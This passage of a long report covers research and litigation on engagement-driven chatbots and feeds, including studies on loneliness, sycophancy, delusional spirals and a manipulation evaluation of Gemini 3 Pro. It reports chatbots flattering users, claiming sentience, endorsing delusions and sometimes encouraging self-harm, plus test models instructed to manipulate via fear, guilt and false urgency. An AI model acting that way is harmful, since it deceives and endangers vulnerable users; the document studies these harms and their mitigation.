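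Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern associated with addiction. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern. This is far from evidence of addiction, because the study measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, and much of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access.

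### Relief from loneliness

Some of the clearest evidence of benefits comes from experiments on loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people spent 15 minutes on one of five activities and rated their loneliness before and after. The second row of the table shows the results for people who talked to a chatbot but believed it was a person.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
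|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with a stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness by about as much as the stranger did. The change for YouTube was not statistically significant. The groups were small, and participants had predicted how lonely they would feel, so they could probably guess what the researchers were testing.

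The same paper reports a week-long study in which people either talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day or only filled in a survey. The chatbot users felt less lonely after each session, with their average loneliness score falling from 36.6 to 30.7. On four of the seven days, they were also significantly less lonely after the session than the survey group. But over the week, loneliness declined at least as quickly in the survey group. The chatbot seems to have given relief each day without making people steadily less lonely.

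That would fit the results of a longer trial at the University of British Columbia, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). In the trial, 296 students in their first term texted another student they didn't know, chatted with an AI designed to be an ideal friend, or wrote one sentence in a journal each day. After two weeks, only those who had texted a student were less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot improved students' mood on the day but reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

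The chatbot expressed more empathy than the students did. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people also need a chance to give support, which a chatbot can't provide. A researcher named Epley offers a similar explanation in Fortune (2026), that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of "being known by another person". The UBC researchers think a chatbot might do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults, than for new students, who are surrounded by potential friends.

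Chatbots built for a specific purpose have also helped users. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students who used a wellbeing app for six weeks reported more positive feelings than a control group, by a third of a standard deviation. The app encouraged them to do things offline, such as thanking someone, which may partly explain the benefit. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that one session with a chatbot reduced distress after a breakup, compared with only answering questionnaires. Four weeks with Therabot, a therapy chatbot, reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders.

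Tappin's objection applies to these benefits as well. The people who did not get Therabot were on a waiting list, and waiting for treatment may make people feel worse. The chatbot's benefits might have looked smaller in a comparison with a human therapist or a support group. But the waiting list is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise have waited months for a therapist.

### What does a chatbot replace?

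A chatbot may be good for someone who would otherwise have sat alone but bad for someone who would otherwise have phoned a friend. Researchers know little about which case is more common. In the three-week trial of sycophantic advice, people who used the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as people who used the neutral one. However, this comparison would not have detected a drop in social time that was equal in both groups.

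*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI, a companion app, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. The researchers interpret this as AI companionship displacing human companionship.

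That is plausible, but the associations are weak and the causation could run in the opposite direction. The data on chatbot use and time with people both come from the second survey. Someone who had moved to a new city that year might see fewer people, feel worse and turn to a chatbot for company, without the chatbot having reduced their time with others. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not complete the second survey, and those who did may have differed from the rest.

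Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people give up the product for a while. These methods could still miss changes that affect everyone. If most people confide in chatbots, a person who gives one up may still find their friends less available to talk because those friends are using chatbots.

### Conversations that became delusional

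None of these trials was designed to study the people in the most serious reports, who became convinced that a chatbot was conscious or that it had helped them make a revolutionary discovery. Researchers can't ethically try to induce such beliefs, so they have studied records of conversations that had already gone wrong.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Many of the 19 came from a support group, and some had already appeared in the news. The researchers used a language model to label each message and checked a sample by hand. They found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages and attributed great significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5%.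 One person began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

The chatbot responded inconsistently to people in danger. Users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of these, but encouraged or assisted it after about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the paper gives two different figures, 33% and 17%, for how often the chatbot encouraged them.

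The logs are direct evidence that chatbots have endorsed delusions and sometimes failed people in crisis. They can't show how often this happens, because the researchers recruited people who reported harm and left out any logs with no sign of delusion. They also can't show that the chatbots caused the delusions, which would require at least a comparison with similar people who used chatbots without coming to harm. Moore and colleagues say that their results are correlations. For example, conversations lasted more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest. Romance may prolong a conversation, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to express romantic interest.

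Journalists have gathered more cases, with less detail about each. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalised and three of whom died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. This is a minimum, since reporters hear about only some cases. But ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, some of whom would have had a crisis that year without it, and a count of cases can't distinguish them from people ChatGPT made ill. The strongest cases are those where the conversation shows how a belief grew and what the chatbot did to encourage it.

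### How many people are at risk?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania (quoted in Raicu, *About chatbot psychosis*). ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users then, so this was about 560,000 people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* adds that 0.15% showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and 0.15% showed signs of emotional dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI called the figures rough and said that the groups overlapped. At the same rate, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users in October 2026 would include about 840,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

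These figures describe the condition of people who use ChatGPT but don't measure ChatGPT's effect on them. People with psychosis use popular software like everyone else, and some may turn to a chatbot because they are already ill.

Something so rare is also hard to measure. Suppose 0.02% of users are in such a crisis, and the detection software finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. The estimated rate would then be 0.07%, and most of the people flagged would not be in crisis. Similarly, Moore and colleagues used software that flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but human readers agreed about only 82 of them. Detection software can also miss people, so the true rate could be higher or lower than OpenAI's estimate.

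Still, even a very rare harm would affect many people at this scale. If chatbots seriously harmed one user in 10,000, they would harm 100,000 of a billion users. A trial with 2,028 participants, like the British one, would have less than a one in five chance of including any of them. A trial would need to be far larger to distinguish the harm from crises that would have happened anyway.

An average can also hide a less extreme harm to a larger group. Suppose a chatbot makes 99% of its users better off by 0.02 standard deviations and the other 1% worse off by a full standard deviation. The average user is about 0.01 standard deviations better off, but among a billion users, ten million are much worse off. The British trial found no average effect on emotional health, which is compatible with this kind of harm. Cheng and colleagues found no sign that sycophancy's effects depended on personality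 or experience with AI, but they tested judgements about everyday conflicts, not psychosis. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, mental health professionals told The New York Times that the people most vulnerable to constant validation include those prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population.

Rare benefits add up in the same way. If a chatbot with a billion users persuaded one in 10,000 of them to get urgent help, that would be 100,000 people, and ordinary trials would miss that effect too.

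OpenAI could study this question much better than outside researchers can. It already runs A/B tests of ChatGPT, and it has software that looks for signs of crisis. By comparing how often those signs appear with each version, it could learn whether one version causes more crises than another, and it has enough users to detect a rare effect. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published such a comparison for the sycophantic update of April 2025 or any other version.

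### Evidence from models that companies have replaced

Most of this research concerns models that are no longer current. The MIT and OpenAI trial and the three-week trial of sycophantic advice both used GPT-4o, which was also one of the eleven models in the *Science* study. GPT-4o appeared in 81% of the conversations that Moore and colleagues analysed, and GPT-5 in about 12%. The British trial used Llama-3.1-70B, and the loneliness experiments used versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

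Findings about how often chatbots misbehave go out of date quickly. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that an updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 92% of automated tests on psychosis and mania, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI ran those tests itself, but the MIT laboratory behind the earlier trial also found that OpenAI's newer model did significantly better in simulated crises, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. The 51% rate of siding with people in the wrong is therefore weak evidence of how chatbots behave in late 2026.

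Findings about how people respond should last longer. In the three-week trial, researchers instructed the same model to be sycophantic, neutral or challenging, so the experiment tested a style of conversation more than a product. People have no obvious reason to react differently to a newer chatbot that flatters them in the same way. Newer chatbots might have stronger effects because they remember past conversations, which the chatbots in that trial did not. But in the British trial, giving the model a memory made little difference, except that people saw it as slightly more of a friend and thought AI seemed more conscious.

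## What could be optimised instead?

If a company stops rewarding flattery and quarrels, whatever it rewards instead will also be a proxy. A better proxy is one that a system can't easily raise without making users better off. Researchers have proposed several and tried some on real platforms.

### Surveys and quality scores

The most common alternatives for feeds are surveys and quality scores. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which already surveyed users about individual posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" A platform can ask only a few users about a few posts, so it trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer and adds that prediction to the ranking formula. When Facebook tried this on political posts for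 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

The predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 with users' real answers, so they explain about 4% of the variation. The wording also matters. People rate almost everything four or five out of five, so YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also try questions until one gives the answers it wants. Former employees say Facebook asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. People may also use their answers to ask for more posts from their own side, as the simulated feed built from Twitter users' ratings suggested.

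A post's quality score is the same for every reader. For example, a classifier might estimate how likely a headline is to be clickbait. Facebook removed several of these scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active. YouTube found a similar pattern when it lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

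According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies usually decide whether to launch a feature based on experiments that run for a week or two. A company that relied on these experiments would have rejected YouTube's change and scrapped Facebook's quality scores, and would have lost users as a result.

Platforms also learn from buttons such as "see less" and "report". Few people use them, and some use them strategically, for instance by reporting posts they want to suppress. Platforms therefore cap the effect of these signals or give less weight to users who seem untrustworthy.

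### Inferring value from behaviour

A company can estimate how strongly clicks and replies indicate that a user values what they see, instead of setting the weights by hand. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this for the notifications that Twitter sends to recommend tweets. They treated value as a hidden variable that influences everything a user does, and linked it to the "See less often" button, which they assumed nobody presses on a notification they value.

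Suppose that users press the button on 10% of the notifications they open but don't value. If they press it on 3% of all the notifications they click, then they didn't value 30% of those notifications, so a click indicates value with a probability of 70%. If they press it on only 1% of the notifications they reply to, the probability for a reply is 90%. The actual estimates were 65% for a click and 93% for a reply. To estimate how often users press the button on notifications they don't value, the researchers compared notifications sent at random with those chosen by an algorithm. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the others.

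The results depend heavily on such assumptions. People often click on a notification to find out what it is, and only then decide they want fewer like it. When the model did not account for this, its estimate of the value of a clicked notification fell from an initial 50% to 32%, so clicking seemed to be a sign of dislike.

The method makes a company state its assumptions, and it can update the weights when habits change. But 93% for a reply looks too high, because X's former head of product blamed predicted replies for ragebait. Someone who replies in anger may never press "See less often", especially if they enjoy the argument, and the method would then count the argument as valued. The paper didn't test whether ranking by inferred value left anyone better off. It recommends comparing the estimates with survey answers, asking users why they press each button, and checking whether more users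 complain or leave.

### Posts that both sides approve of

"Bridging" ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of post A, while 45% of each approve of post B. Post A has the higher average approval, 50% to 45%, but a formula that ranks posts by the lower of the two parties' figures puts post B first, 45% to 10%. Twitter used a related method to choose which user-written corrections to display under misleading tweets, and its researchers found that people rated the chosen corrections as more helpful.

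In one of the five feeds that Stray and colleagues tested in a six-month experiment, a language model judged whether the average Republican and the average Democrat would both find a political post valuable, interesting and engaging. The feed replaced other political posts with those that passed. Among the 1,433 people who had this feed, polarisation fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. This feed was the only one of the five that reduced time spent on X.

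Two other feeds did better. Promoting constructive posts while demoting insults and outrage reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations, with no significant effect on how users rated their experience. Adding news from reliable sources reduced it by 0.044 but made users' experience worse. All five feeds had estimated reductions in polarisation, so the experiment is only weak evidence that cross-party approval works less well than the others.

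It would also be open to manipulation. People can set up accounts that pose as the other side if a platform counts real approval, or learn what kind of writing the model scores highly if a language model predicts approval. An accurate report that embarrasses one party will score badly, however important it is.

### Ratings given after the outcome

People usually rate a chatbot's advice before anyone knows whether it was good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who asks which of three televisions has 8K resolution. None does, but a chatbot trained on immediate ratings says that two do. The shopper is pleased and rates the conversation highly.

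The researchers trained small Llama models to advise simulated customers. Buying an unsuitable product scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable one scored up to 1, depending on the price. When customers rated the chatbot straight after talking to it, their satisfaction rose during training but their score fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. When customers found out how the purchase had turned out before rating the chatbot, both satisfaction and the score rose. A study with human participants also favoured the second method.

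A language model can simulate the outcome of a chatbot's advice, so a company doesn't have to wait for it. The simulation doesn't include the chatbot's sales pitch, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. This works well for televisions, whose resolution anyone can check, but it would be much harder to simulate whether somebody was right to leave their partner. The outcome also has to be judged late enough, because a rating given the day after an enjoyable first cigarette would still reward the advice to try smoking.

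### Training for long-term wellbeing

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every AI company should offer at least one mode that it trains and tests for users' long-term wellbeing. Users would choose this mode themselves, and could ask the chatbot to carry out requests, think through a problem with them, or challenge them as a coach would.

Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's mixed romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be right the first time. If the assistant repeats it for weeks, it can keep the user from accepting that the other person probably isn't interested, but rating each reply separately would not penalise this pattern.

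They suggest several training signals at different costs. The cheapest would score each reply on qualities that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping the user see another person's point of view. A more expensive signal would come from a model that predicts from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out. The most expensive would compare whole conversations by what users report days or weeks later, such as how much regret they feel.

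This proposal has not been tested by training a model, and each signal has a weakness. A chatbot could learn to ask "Have you considered her side?" in every reply without helping anyone. It could also learn to exploit errors in the predictive model, as chatbots already do with reward models. A chatbot that talks to someone daily can also affect how they judge their own life, and therefore how they answer the follow-up questions.

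*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends measuring separately what a chatbot does, how people's use of it changes, and how they fare. It also notes that the updated report of the month-long ChatGPT trial, in which nearly a thousand people used the chatbot daily, found no significant effects of the assigned formats and topics. If effects are this difficult to detect, it will be hard to work out which replies to reward.

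### Giving other people a veto

People who ask for advice about a quarrel describe it from their own side, and the person they quarrelled with never rates the answer. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method meant to take that person's view into account. For each conflict, the model lists the other people affected and keeps the three most relevant. It writes ten possible replies, some of them from those people's points of view. A frozen copy of the model then judges whether each person, including the user, would find each reply's stance acceptable. Training teaches the model to favour replies that everyone would accept over replies that anyone would reject. The model simulates all these people's judgements, so the method needs no human judgements of the training examples.

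| Test | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a stated plan to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Clears a user whom a Reddit forum judged to be in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Clears both people when each tells their own side | 62.9% | 26.6% | 0% |
| Gap from people's rate of endorsement, general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points | 0 |

These are large improvements, but the top row counts only replies that took a clear stance. For one of the models, Qwen3-8B, such replies made up 16% of the total before training and 86% afterwards, so open endorsements fell by less, as a share of all replies, than the table suggests. Taking a stance more often was itself useful here. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, a model that the researchers had trained to stay neutral replied, "Your feelings are valid".

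Training also made the model more likely to blame users whom the forum had cleared. At one point it began to answer as if it were the injured party, describing its own hurt feelings, until an extra round of training stopped this. The simulated people may reflect the model's stereotypes, and nobody has tested whether users who get this advice treat others better or feel better themselves.

### Why not just warn people?

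Adding a warning label takes far less work than retraining a model. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, a banner that also said it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or a banner that said both and warned of harm to relationships and wellbeing.

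Telling people only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the warnings did not reliably make people less sure that they had been right, or more willing to reconcile.

The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The strongest warning reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.09 standard deviations, close to its effect of 0.11 on perceived objectivity. The 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 0.20 to an increase of 0.02, so a modest benefit is possible. The estimated effect on willingness to make up was practically zero. This is good evidence that warnings can't replace a less sycophantic chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that one reason is that people felt just as understood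 by the chatbot with the label as without it.

### Testing for manipulation before release

Whatever a company optimises, it still needs to check what the model has learned. Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro is the most detailed published example of such a check. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, unlike persuasion by facts and arguments.

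The researchers recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each gave an opinion on a public policy, on how to divide money between two funds, or on which of two food supplements was better. Some then talked to a model that had a hidden goal of changing or strengthening that opinion and was told to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive. The rest read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or spending part of their bonus payment. They learned only at the end that the organisations and products were invented.

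The table gives percentages calculated from the study's counts. The rows for changed opinions include only people who had started on the opposite side.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Finance: changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
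| Health: changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: spent bonus money on it | 10% | 10% | 11% |

A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of those from the model given only a hidden goal. Yet the two models changed about as many minds on policy, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of opinion.

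This is why the test measures both tactics and changed minds. A developer who counted only tactics would think one version more than three times as dangerous as the other, when it was hardly more effective, and one who counted only changed minds couldn't tell manipulation from a good argument. The instruction to manipulate can matter, since on health it raised the share of people who switched supplements from 41% to 55%. Results also differed between countries, particularly between India and the other two, so findings from one place or topic may not apply to another.

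Counting tactics is unreliable. The language model agreed with experts on 95% of clear cases, but it agreed with ordinary raters on only 57% of hard cases, where random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

The study did not cover companionship, and its models had been told to influence people. A chatbot trained on engagement would have no such instruction, so any manipulation would come from habits it learned in training. To look for these habits, a developer could give the old and new versions the same ordinary conversations and compare how often each uses manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues ran a similar test with simulated users and found such tactics in 1.9% of replies when the model was told only to help. The developer could then check whether real users of the new version find it harder to leave, or follow worse advice. The test should include users with different vulnerabilities,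 because the chatbots that learned to manipulate 2% of users looked normal to everyone else. Simulated users alone are not enough, because the model told to manipulate used tactics in 64.5% of its replies to them, about twice the rate with real people.

### Wellbeing is a proxy too

Changes to ranking have small effects on what people say about their lives in questionnaires. Cunningham and colleagues report that these changes typically shift broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations reliably, a company needs about 6,300 answers from each of two groups. A large platform can collect that many when it compares two whole feeds, but not for every post or reply. Narrower goals, such as reducing strangers' unwanted contact with teenagers, have worked better.

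An average can also rise because unhappy users leave. If 60 users rate their lives at 7 out of 10 and 40 rate theirs at 4, the average is 5.8. If the 40 leave, it rises to 7 although nobody is better off. To catch this, companies would have to follow up with people who quit, and users might reasonably object to an AI company asking about their lives for months. Anderson and colleagues answer that follow-ups should be voluntary and collect as little data as possible. They add that companies already optimise for engagement, which affects people's lives without anyone checking how.

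### Who decides what is good for a user?

Somebody has to choose the survey question, the button that defines value, or the forum whose verdicts count as correct. Penalties for changing users' preferences also depend on someone's choices. Critics say a company is being paternalistic and imposing its own values when it trains a chatbot to give people what is good for them instead of what they ask for.

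In reply to the charge of paternalism, Anderson and colleagues say that users should choose the mode, see a short reason whenever the chatbot disagrees with them, and be able to overrule it or switch it off. Someone who hires a strict coach has chosen to be treated that way, so the coaching isn't paternalistic. Optimising for engagement also imposes a judgement about what users should get, and few users agreed to it.

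The reply is convincing for people who opt in, but few may do so. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did, whereas 35% left them hidden when that was the default. A wellbeing mode that users have to find could miss most of those it would help, including people who enjoy flattery too much to turn it off. Making the mode the default would reach them, but the company would again be deciding for them. Anderson and colleagues accept that defaults and labels can steer people, and want outsiders to audit both. A default with a visible off switch seems a fair compromise, at least for a change as mild as less flattery.

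### Would users leave?

A company that stops optimising for engagement may lose users to one that doesn't. In the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. But if a company keeps predicted engagement in its formula and adds other signals, the loss can be small, and time spent can even rise. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the altered feeds reduced daily time spent per user by 0.37 minutes on Facebook but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. YouTube and Facebook both found that favouring quality benefited them in the long term.

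Chatbot companies have less evidence to guide them. People's preference for flattering chatbots suggests that users would at first choose a flattering rival over a franker chatbot. Over a year, they might come to prefer the franker one if they noticed that its advice turned out better. No company seems to have published a test of this, but one could give a random group of users the franker version for a year or two and count how many were still using it at the end, as Facebook did with its quality scores.

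## What have courts and lawmakers done about engagement-seeking design?

A company that makes its product less compelling risks losing users to its rivals, but a law can bind all of them at once, and the threat of lawsuits can also pressure them to change. In the United States, lawsuits have so far changed social media more than legislation has, while lawmakers have focused on chatbots that children use. The European Union has broader rules on manipulation and on the design of large platforms.

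### Suing over the design instead of the posts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US federal law from 1996, bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. If a video about extreme dieting harms a teenager, the family can generally sue whoever made the video but not the platform that carried it.

Plaintiffs have therefore begun to sue over features that companies built themselves, such as autoplay, notifications and endless feeds. They argue that a company owes its users a reasonably safe design, as a carmaker does, and that these features encourage compulsive use whatever the posts are about. This approach had an early success in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast the user was moving. Parents said the filter had encouraged their sons to drive recklessly. A federal appeals court let them sue because their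 complaint was about the product's design, not anything a user had posted.

A second approach is to accuse the company of deception. State consumer protection laws forbid misleading the public about a product, so a state can sue a company for calling an app safe when its own research suggested otherwise. The company made those statements itself, so Section 230 is much less of an obstacle.

Judges disagree about which features of social media apps count as design and which count as publishing. In 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who has more than 3,000 social media cases before her in Los Angeles, dismissed claims that treated the apps as defective products but allowed claims that the companies had designed them negligently. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees a similar number of cases in federal court, ruled the same year that Section 230 blocked design claims about some features, including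 the lack of default time limits and the algorithms that promote addictive use. She allowed claims about others, such as weak parental controls. Ranking is the hardest feature to classify because choosing what to show people is a large part of publishing.

### The verdicts of March 2026

The first of these cases to reach a verdict was that of K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said that addiction to social media had caused her depression and anxiety. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent. Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* reports that the jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages after finding that the companies had acted with malice. The jury split 10 to 2 on questions about negligent design, which is enough for a verdict in a California civil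 trial.

Google said the case rested on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which it describes as a streaming platform, not a social media site. Both companies asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside. Kuhl refused in June, finding substantial evidence that Meta's design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports. The judge had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content, according to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026). Meta replied that the plaintiffs' theory is an improper way to get around Section 230 and the right to free speech. Meta appealed in July, and Google said it would too.

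The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a deception case. The state had accused the company of misleading users about safety and enabling child sexual exploitation (Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*).

Meta's share of the K.G.M. award was $4.2 million, about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue. But the trial was a "bellwether", a test case meant to show what thousands of similar cases might be worth. The same award in 3,000 cases would cost Meta about $12.6 billion.

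Later test cases have provided little information because the companies keep settling them. TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled with the next plaintiff, who dropped the case against Meta in July. The following trial was to test Snapchat's design, but Snap settled with two teenagers in early November, days after Meta did. In Bansal (2026), *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson suggests that companies are settling even cases they might win to avoid risking a massive verdict. Settlements set no precedent, so whether the design theory survives now depends largely on the appeals.

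### What Meta agreed to

Four states took Meta to trial in Oakland on August 18, 2026. Eight days later, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia for up to $17.1 billion, as Bansal and Hendrix report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The court entered the judgment the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. Florida and New Mexico did not take part, and Florida's attorney general called the sum "peanuts". Spread over ten years, the annual amount is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

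The changes to the product matter more here than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main ones, which apply to users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications by default at night or during school hours
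- no display of the number of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a feed that is not personalised

Meta must also do more to detect users' ages and must give an independent auditor access to its data, systems and staff. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), most of the obligations last ten years and the courts can enforce them, but private individuals gain no new right to sue.

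If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) urges TikTok and YouTube to join, because teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". This argument serves Meta's interests, but it is probably correct.

Meta's settlement with states limits how long teenagers can use a feed but does not change what the feed is trained to do. During the two permitted hours, Meta can still rank posts by predicted engagement for anyone who keeps the personalised feed. Few users may switch away from it, since hardly anyone hid like counts when Meta made that optional. The privacy group EPIC objects that the settlement does little to restrict Meta's use of personal data (EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026)).

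### The suits against chatbot makers

Section 230 protects a company from liability for information that somebody else provided. That defence is hard to apply to sentences the company's own model wrote, and courts have rejected it for chatbots, according to Stan (2026), *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. But design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot than in a feed. An endless feed is the same feature whatever it contains, whereas sycophancy consists of what the chatbot writes.

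On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and that OpenAI engaged in unfair and deceptive trade practices. It also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of deceptively presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not. The states also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. To support their case, they cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was working, in Bernard and Hendrix's summary, to "manipulate users, juice engagement,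 and build dependency".

Private plaintiffs have also sued. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed a dozen complaints in California before October, and the state's courts have combined many of them into a single proceeding, number 5431. The group filed four more on October 14 and expects the courts to add them to that proceeding.

In one of the earliest private suits, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, alleged that ChatGPT had fostered his dependence on it and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied causing the death in a court filing in November 2025, saying that Raine had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI says publicly that it does not optimise for time spent. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 gives the states some support, but it does not show that OpenAI set out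 to create dependence.

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. *AI Chatbots* (JCOTS, 2026), a report by a commission of Virginia's legislature, summarises the alleged conduct as "deceptive, addictive design loops to hook minors". In October Kentucky released previously secret parts of its complaint, in which it alleges that in 2025 the company's chatbots encouraged users, some of them children, to starve and injure themselves. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Oberoi could not reproduce this behaviour, and that Character.AI has since stopped minors from having open-ended chats and added tools for crises.

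If true, these allegations would be strong evidence of poor safeguards, but weaker evidence that the pursuit of engagement produced the chatbot's replies. In one alleged conversation, the chatbot insulted a user who was worried about their weight, which might not encourage someone to keep using it. Kentucky would need other evidence to show that link, such as internal documents about what the company measured.

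### What American chatbot laws require

States passed 16 chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, according to JCOTS. A White House order discourages burdensome state laws on AI but makes an exception for child safety, which is one reason several states focused on minors. The table compares two of the 2026 laws with the two that New York and California passed in 2025.

| Law | Disclosure and crisis response | Limits on engagement techniques |
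|---|---|---|
| New York (2025) | Reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm | None |
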